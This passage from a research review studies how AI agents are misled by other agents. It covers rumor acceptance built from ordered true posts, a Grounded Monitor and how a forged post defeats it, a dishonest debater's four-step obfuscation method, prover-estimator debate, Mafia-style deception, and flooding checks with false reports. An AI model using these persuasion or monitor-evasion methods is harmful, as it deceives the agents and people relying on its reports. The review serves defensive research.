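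Careful construction also raised acceptance. On the *Charlie Hebdo* event, the full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt. Acceptance was 63.5% without the third agent's feedback and 69.7% without the agent that ordered the posts. These versions also differed in their prompts and number of model calls, so the figures don't isolate the effect of order.

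The answer format may have raised the acceptance rates. Models could answer only "true" or "false", so they had no suitable answer for a rumor they found plausible but unproven. Some posts also came close to stating the rumor. One rumor was that the suspect in the Ottawa shooting had converted to Islam, and a draft about the shooting said that reports had mentioned a conversion. Accepting that rumor requires much less inference than concluding that Merabet died first.

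Hu and colleagues also describe the models as overconfident. In 56 of 84 model-event pairs, the model reported a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumor in at least half of all runs. But the model was rating its own summary and hadn't yet seen the rumor, so the figure doesn't measure confidence in the rumor.

### A rumor need not be false

The rumors came from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) describes a rumor as a claim that is unverified when posted, and that evidence may later show to be true or false or may leave unresolved. Professional journalists labelled the rumors in PHEME as true, false or unverified.

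Hu and colleagues used the false and unverified claims as targets. Their totals for each event match those in Kochkina and colleagues' table, which implies that 402 of the 1,090 targets were false and 688 were unverified. For Ferguson, only 8 of 274 were false. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often a model accepted a claim that the posts didn't establish, not how often it ended up with a false belief.

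The match also shows that 1,090 is a count of conversations, many of which repeat the same rumor. For a later experiment, the researchers removed duplicates and had 158 left. The main results may rest on a similarly small number. The Putin event officially had 126 targets, but ten of the 14 models had acceptance rates for it that were multiples of 1/30. Six rumors judged five times each would produce that pattern.

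*Lying with Truths*, the earlier version from January 2026, made stronger claims about much the same results. It called the targets "fabrications" and marked all six of its illustrated examples as contrary to the truth. It defined a successful attack as one that makes a false explanation more believable than the true one. The later paper tests only whether a model accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't establish, which fits the unverified rumors better.

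The claim about reasoning also became narrower. The earlier abstract stated that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. The later paper reports that asking two small models to reason step by step raised acceptance on one event by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points, differences that could be due to chance. The largest GPT-4.1 model accepted fewer rumors than the two smaller ones, which also counts against a general rule. *Lying with Truths* suggested defenses but tested none, while the later study added a monitor and several control experiments.

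### Five agents that read the same posts

Asking several agents failed to catch most of these errors in tests by Hu and colleagues. When five copies of a model judged each rumor, their majority vote accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumors, depending on the model family. A separate judge model that was given the posts and the five agents' reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

The judge, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had accepted 76.8% of rumors in the main test, so reviewing the reports may have helped slightly. In the Ottawa example, it rejected a rumor that four of the five agents had accepted. But the judge was still susceptible and saw the same posts, and the reports gave it arguments but no new evidence.

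Voting works best when most agents are right and they make different mistakes. If each agent independently accepted a rumor with probability 0.7, a majority of five would accept it 84% of the time. The actual rates were closer to those of single agents, which suggests that the five agents tended to accept the same rumors.

An example with invented numbers shows how little their agreement may be worth. Suppose several review agents read the same log entries and report whether Alice approved the refund:

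- If she approved it, each agent reports an approval with probability 0.9.
- If she didn't, there is a 30% chance that the entries are misleading. Each agent then wrongly reports an approval with probability 0.9.
- If she didn't and the entries are clear, each agent makes that mistake with probability 0.1.

The payment agent starts out thinking that an approval is as likely as not, and every report it receives says that Alice approved.

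| Matching reports | Probability of approval, if the reports were independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 77% |

With *n* matching reports, the odds of an approval rise by a factor of

0.9ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ)

This factor can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many agents agree, because most agents that read a misleading entry draw the wrong conclusion. If one more agent checked a separate record with the same error rates and also reported an approval, the probability would rise from 77% to 90%, a larger increase than any number of agents rereading the first log could produce.

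The payment agent should therefore count separate records rather than agents, so each report has to name the records it used. Hu and colleagues also suggest noting which connections an agent added itself, so that later readers don't mistake a repeated inference for a new fact. The records must also come from different sources, unlike a group of web pages that one persuader wrote.

### Influence and support

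A receiver might also check how strongly each post sways it, since a misleading series of posts may depend on one especially influential post. Hu and colleagues tested this with six small open models. They showed each model one post at a time and measured how far the post moved the model toward accepting the rumor. They then removed the most influential post from the full series.

Removing the influential post reversed an acceptance in 15.5% of the series on average, compared with 4.8% when another post was removed at random. But adding the influential post to ordinary reports about the same event didn't consistently make the rumor more believable, so its effect depended partly on the posts around it.

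The researchers found that good evidence can have the same effect, using invented worlds in which they knew every fact. If one record places event A before B and another places B before C, then A came before C, even though that order appears in neither record. They wrote some stories whose conclusions followed from the facts in this way and others whose conclusions didn't.

They then tested a rule that flagged a story if its posts differed unusually in how strongly they affected the model. In three models, the rule flagged 73–100% of the misleading stories and 81–100% of the supported ones. A receiver therefore can't use the strength of its reaction to judge whether a conclusion follows, and has to examine the connection between the facts and the claim.

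### Grounded Monitor

Hu and colleagues' monitor, called Grounded Monitor, asks whether any single post directly supports the claim. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1-mini labels each post as direct support, a suggestion, evidence against the claim, or irrelevant. Direct support means that the post alone, if accurate, would make the claim true.
2. A program sets the suggestions aside and checks whether any direct support remains.
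3. The program calculates how strongly the posts promote the claim.
4. If they promote it strongly without any direct support, the monitor warns the agent.

For example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals suggest that an airport has closed. A post quoting an accurate official closure notice would directly support that claim.

The score in step 3, called salience, is

salience = (*d* + *s* − *c*) / (*n*/2, rounded up)

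where *d*, *s* and *c* are the numbers of posts that directly support, suggest and contradict the claim, and *n* is the total number of posts. The program limits the score to between 0 and 1, and the monitor can warn at 0.5 or above. If three of seven posts suggest that Merabet died first and the rest are irrelevant, the score is 3/4. With no direct support, the monitor issues a warning.

The labels indicate what a post would establish if it were accurate. A forged post stating that police had confirmed Merabet as the first victim would count as direct support and prevent the warning. The monitor therefore needs separate checks on each post's source.

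In a test on the 158 distinct rumors, the monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading series but only 4.4% of series made from randomly chosen ordinary posts about the same events. The two kinds of series were fairly easy to tell apart, because random posts rarely promote the particular claim.

The researchers then measured whether the warning improved decisions. They tested four small open models on the 158 rumors and 80 true claims, and prepared posts for the true claims by the same procedure as for the rumors. A model was correct if it accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumor. Accuracy rose by 11.2–29.0 points with the original names, and by 5.6–13.7 points when the researchers replaced the names with fictional ones and generated new posts.

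The warning told the model to answer "uncertain" if the posts only suggested the claim. Models could give that answer only when the monitor was in use, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the warning. Some of it may have come from letting the models express doubt.

The scoring also favors caution, because about two-thirds of the claims were rumors. A model that accepted no claims would score 158/238 (66.4%). With the monitor, models scored 68.3–76.8% when names were fictional, and every model scored lower with the original names. These results are much better than those of models that accepted most rumors, but only modestly better than accepting nothing.

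### True conclusions that need several sources

The gain in accuracy can hide a large drop in the number of true claims a model accepts. Suppose a model judges equal numbers of rumors and true claims, and accepts 70% of the rumors and 90% of the true claims. Its accuracy is 60%. If a warning reduced those rates to 20% and 45%, accuracy would rise to about 68%, but the model would accept only half as many true claims as before. These rates are invented, but the monitor's labels suggest that such a loss is possible.

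| Type of claim | True claims with direct support found | Rumors with direct support found |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact, such as a number of deaths | 40.3% of 72 | 6.7% of 120 |
| An interpretation, such as "the plane descended rapidly" | 25.0% of 8 | 5.3% of 38 |

Overall, the monitor found no direct support for 61.2% of the true claims. It would probably have issued a warning for most of these, since the posts promoted true claims about as strongly as rumors. In some cases the posts may not have established the claim, which would make "uncertain" the sensible answer. The scoring was based on whether the claim was true, so it still counted that answer as a mistake.

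In other cases, several posts may together establish a claim that no single post does. The monitor still labels such posts as suggestions. The test included only eight true interpretations, so it provides little evidence about how often this matters.

Suppose the coding agent tells the payment agent that a refund for order 81 needs no approval, and sends three records. The current refund policy requires no approval for refunds under $500 if the customer has returned the goods. The order record shows a price of $120, and the warehouse record shows that the customer returned everything. The claim follows only from all three records together, so Grounded Monitor would probably warn against it even though it is correct.

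Hu and colleagues propose extending the monitor to such cases, but they haven't tested the extension. The extended monitor would list the facts a conclusion needs, link each one to a source and check the steps between them. To conclude that a plane descended rapidly, for example, it would need altitude readings from two different times and confirmation that both came from the same aircraft.

An evidence rule could use the same approach. For the refund, ordinary code can confirm that the records refer to the same order, that the amount is below the limit and that the customer returned the goods. If no one has written such a rule, the receiver should list the facts it needs before reading the persuader's account, because the persuader could omit one of them.

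In the Merabet example, the list would include "nobody died before him", and the receiver would find no post establishing it. For Alice's approval, the list would include her decision on order 81. The entries showing that she opened the request and that its status changed wouldn't meet that requirement, so the payment agent would return "undecided" and ask for the record of her decision.

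## Claims that cannot be checked

When the payment agent finds no record of Alice's decision, it can return "undecided" and ask for one. For other claims, no record exists or checking would take more resources than anyone will commit. The acceptance model above suggests that a persuader will prefer to make these claims.

### Why the check fails

| Kind of claim | Example from one agent to another | Why the check fails | What would make it checkable |
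|---|---|---|---|
| Private observation | "I saw a crushed parcel on the live warehouse camera." | The camera saves no video | Access to a recording, if the shop had made one |
| Intention | "I will use the customer list only to send refund notices." | No record shows what an agent will decide later | Nothing, though narrow permissions can make the promise unnecessary |
| Forecast | "Fewer than 2% of customers will return the new kettle." | The event has not happened yet | Time |
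| Value judgment | "Loyal customers deserve refunds after the deadline." | The disagreement is not about a fact | Nothing, though the shop's owner can decide |
| Something did not happen | "Nobody has refunded order 81 before." | A search can miss a record | Access to a log that contains every refund |
| Long argument | "These 1,000 steps prove that the new software never pays twice." | The receiver can't inspect every step | Time and money, sometimes more than anyone has |

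Some of these claims can be partly checked. If an agent argues that loyal customers deserve late refunds because they spend more, a database query can test whether they do spend more. The payment agent can then ask the owner whether higher spending justifies a late refund.

The receiver can check the kettle forecast by waiting, but some forecasts are harder to check. If an agent gives a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver by Friday and the supplier doesn't, 70% may still have been a good estimate. The receiver needs many forecasts from the same agent to see whether events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

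A search can make it more likely that something did not happen without proving it. Suppose the payment agent thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has already refunded order 81. It runs a search that would find an existing refund nine times out of ten, and the search returns nothing. The chance of an earlier refund is now

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

It would be better if the payment software could not release money without recording the payment in a single ledger. If a search of the whole ledger then found no record of a payment, that would show the software had not made it.

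### Arguments too long to inspect

A single inference can be hard to check, as in Kadaboina's format for claims, and a long argument contains many. But a receiver doesn't always have to read the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that submits a large software change. A reviewing agent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding agent traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses an outside library. The coding agent cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

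Recursive debate reduces a long argument to one small claim, but it works only if the reviewer can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debates on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

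Claims about RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography, show how a debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. Efficient tests show that RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on finding the factors. The honest debater can say only that the argument has an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

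Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They had more trouble with the physics questions, where a dishonest debater could use the following method:

1. Choose a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it would support the answer and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
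3. Argue that it is true and that the answer follows from it.
4. Repeat the process many times.

If the answer is wrong, the debater ends up with many false claims that support it. The debater never has to know which claims are false, so an honest but mistaken agent might produce a similar argument.

A judge can't identify these arguments by their length, because honest arguments were long too. Two honest arguments had around 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single statement to side with the honest debater on it.

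Random checks don't help much either when a single false step can ruin an argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the payment agent checks 20 at random. If one step is false, the agent finds it only 2% of the time. If the agent started out 50% confident that the argument was sound, finding no error raises its confidence to only 50.5%. But if the argument could fail only when at least 100 steps were false, the same 20 checks would find an error in a failed argument at least 88% of the time, and finding none would raise the agent's confidence to about 89%. Barnes and Christiano likewise conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

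### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to this problem with a debate in which the doubter doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. In simplified form, the debate works as follows:

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
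3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. The two models repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until they reach a statement that a person can judge.

In the last round, the prover's score is

*a*(*h* − *p*)

where *p* is the estimator's probability and *h* is 1 if the person judges the statement true and 0 otherwise. The prover sets *a* to 1 if it called the probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator gets the opposite score. Earlier rounds reward the prover for finding inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities.

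Suppose the prover's conclusion needs ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can report that one of the ten is false, so the conclusion fails, and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Calling it too high also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw. If the prover can tell that all ten subclaims are true, it can call 90% too low and gain 0.1 every time.

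Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that an estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is obfuscated. The proof treats the person's judgment as correct and makes three main assumptions:

- An honest prover can break the problem down in at least one way that leaves it able to answer every subclaim.
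- The number of subclaims at each step stays small.
- The conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on it.

An argument's stability can be measured with a number, *ρ*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. For example, suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a *ρ* of 10, because a 10% doubt about each one can add up to certainty that one of them is false.

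The method takes a lot of computation when *ρ* is high. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the argument with ten necessary subclaims. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this score, or they can outweigh the effect of honesty, and the bound on its computation grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The bound also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is 10. A trained model might need far less computation, but the proof doesn't show this.

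If an argument has only unstable breakdowns, the protocol rejects it even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. They also disclose that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

A payment agent doesn't get this guarantee just by asking a peer for probabilities. The result concerns models trained against each other over many questions, where the estimator develops its strategy against a particular prover. A persuader that the payment agent meets once may behave differently. The payment agent can still require the coding agent to remove reasonable doubt, for example by asking for enough tests that the case for the software doesn't depend on any single one.

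### Persuasion when nothing can settle the question

*Reasoning or Rambling?* found that models were generally easier to persuade on debatable claims, which have no right answer, than on exam questions they had first answered correctly. The study had seven models, some tested both with and without reasoning, try to persuade each other. It used 1,000 debatable claims, and the model being persuaded could support, oppose or be neutral about each one.

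The two sets of rates aren't strictly comparable. On debatable claims, the persuader had to move the receiver only one step, such as from support to neutral, while on exam questions it had to get the receiver to replace a correct answer with a particular wrong one. The persuaders also had different instructions for the two tasks. A receiver that becomes neutral about a debatable claim hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

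The researchers also passed arguments along chains of agents. Each agent argued for whatever answer it held after reading the previous message. The table shows how often the last agent, DeepSeek-R1, adopted the answer that the previous agent argued for.

| Messages in the chain | Debatable claims | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| 3, with the middle agents swapped | 22.2% | 10.0% |
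| 4 | 21.2% | 5.7% |

The gap between the two tasks was small with one message and grew when other agents restated the argument, perhaps because their wording suited the receiver better. But swapping the two middle agents lowered the rate by 9.5 points, so the order of the agents may matter as much as their number.

In another test, text that contained no reasons persuaded a small model, even on exam questions. A persuader's ordinary argument changed 46.3% of the model's correct answers, and adding the persuader's reasoning raised this to 65.8%. When random tokens of the same length replaced the reasoning, the figure was still 61.6%, and when the conclusion was repeated instead, it was 70.9%. A receiver that can't check a claim should therefore be careful not to treat a longer message as better supported. A prompt telling receivers to look for misleading statements made them harder to persuade,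 but the researchers warn that it can also suppress useful changes of mind.

Hidden-role games present a similar problem. In Mafia, some players secretly belong to the mafia, and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. Suppose three players are left: a mafia member, a detective who has secretly learned that player's role, and an ordinary villager. The first two each say, "I am the detective, and the other one is mafia." The villager has the deciding vote but cannot check either claim against a record. If the mafia member copies the detective's behavior perfectly, the villager can only guess and will be right half the time.

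*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) has language models play Mini-Mafia, a small version of the game Mafia that involves the three skills in the title. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses Mafia to compare how well models and people deceive. Researchers know every player's role in such games, so they can score claims that the players themselves can't check. Ju and colleagues also hid a persuader in their debates, and the model that read the transcripts rarely identified it.

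The villager has to vote, but a payment agent usually doesn't have to choose a side. If the coding agent and a testing agent accuse each other of being compromised, the payment agent can stop acting on messages from both until a person investigates.

### What the receiver can do

Suppose a warehouse agent reports damaged parcels that it saw on the live camera, and each report would trigger a $120 refund. The payment agent has five alternatives to simply accepting the reports:

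- **Reject them.** This stops every lie, but honest customers with damaged goods get nothing.
- **Discount them.** The payment agent gives more weight to senders that have been right before. New agents have no record, and a persuader can build a good one with small true claims before it tells an expensive lie.
- **Take only reversible steps.** The shop can give store credit that it can cancel for a week. This helps only if the lie comes to light during that week.
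- **Ask for a checkable consequence.** If the parcel arrived crushed, the customer should be able to photograph the damage. Some honest customers will have thrown the goods away, and some photographs will be fake.
- **Refer them to a person.** Someone can call the customer and inspect the returned goods, which costs wages and time.

The table compares these policies for 100 reports, of which 90 are true. All the figures are invented. Refusing a true report costs the shop $30 in lost business, and paying a false one costs $120.

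| Policy | True reports refused | False reports paid | Other costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 10 | None | $1,200 |
| Reject everything | 90 | 0 | None | $2,700 |
| Discount by sender's record | 31 | 1 | None | $1,050 |
| Give credit that the shop can cancel | 0 | 5 | $90 for delays | $690 |
| Ask for a photograph | 18 | 2 | None | $780 |
| Refer to a person | 0 | 0 | $600 in wages | $600 |

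For the third policy, the payment agent accepts a report only if the probability that it is true is greater than

120 / (120 + 30) = 80%

One sender's reports are true 59 times out of 60, so the payment agent accepts them. Another sender's reports are true 31 times out of 40, or 78%, so the agent rejects them. If a mistaken payment cost $1,200 instead, the threshold for accepting a report would rise to about 98%, which only the first sender would meet, and barely.

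Referral is cheapest here because the person costs $6 a report and makes no mistakes. A persuader can change that by sending 1,000 more false reports, which would cost the persuader almost nothing and the shop $6,000. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, calls this response-cost asymmetry and suggests deposits or random audits as possible remedies, but leaves their design to future work. Asking for more evidence can also expose private information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even an honest debate can disclose information that should stay private.

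The right policy depends on the kind of claim. A sender's record is useful for judging its forecasts, because the receiver can eventually check them against outcomes. A value judgment should go to the person with the authority to make it.

### Evidence first, standing second

Liu combines several of these policies in a proposed system for agents that work for different people. Each person has a permanent log, even as agents come and go. An agent that receives a claim first looks for independent evidence. It considers the sender's standing, which includes its record and authority, only if the evidence is out of reach or nobody will pay for the check. Even then, standing is "a discount rate, not a verdict." If the stakes are high and no check can decide the claim, the two people responsible for the agents resolve it.

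An agent can record routine notices on its own. A judgment, such as whether someone has met an obligation, needs signatures from both sides. The receiving agent reads the facts and records its own conclusion before it opens the sender's, so the sender's opinion can't influence it. If the two conclusions differ, or the receiver doesn't answer in time, the matter goes to the people. A claim that gets no answer is logged as unanswered, never as agreed.

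Liu tested part of this approach with one model, Claude Opus 5, on 53 factual questions. In most trials, the model received another agent's answer, either with the question or after recording its own. With full tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code, while in the restricted version it could only search. The table shows some of the results from 1,908 trials.

| What the model received | Tools | Adopted the false answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
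|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | Search only | 0% | 32.5% | 45.5 |
| False claim first | Full | 4.2% | 95.3% | 90.9 |
| False claim first | Search only | 54.2% | 34.0% | 69.2 |
| False claim first, labelled as unverified | Search only | 49.5% | 33.5% | 63.6 |
| False claim after the model's own answer | Search only | 31.6% | 37.8% | 63.4 |
| True claim first | Search only | – | 99.5% | 77.2 |

The ability to check made the largest difference, and the warning label had little effect. Recording an answer first reduced adoption of the false claim by about 23 points but raised accuracy by less than 4, because the model was usually wrong even without the claim, and resisting it often meant keeping a different wrong answer. The model kept 65 of the 68 correct answers it had recorded before seeing the false claim.

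Harmful revision in the strict sense was therefore rare, but the false claim still did harm. When it came first, it raised the model's confidence by almost 24 points and hardly changed its accuracy. An agent that might have reported "undecided" could then pass on a wrong answer with more confidence. Rejecting every claim would also have done harm, because a true claim raised accuracy from 32.5% to 99.5%.

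Liu treats all these results as exploratory. The plan registered before the experiment allowed fewer than 5% of trials in each condition to exceed the limit on tool use, but 15.5% of all trials exceeded it. Liu also chose questions that the model couldn't answer from memory and whose answers didn't appear on the first page of search results, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary work. The prompts also differed in length, which could explain part of the benefit of answering first.

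The experiment didn't test whether standing is a good fallback, or whether the signatures and human arbitration would work between different people's agents. Liu uses a working version of the internal part, whose shared log had coordinated 1,048 tasks by July 2026. Those tasks all belonged to one person, so none involved a dispute between two owners. Liu also leaves open whether agents would use standing as evidence or just defer to senders with a good reputation.
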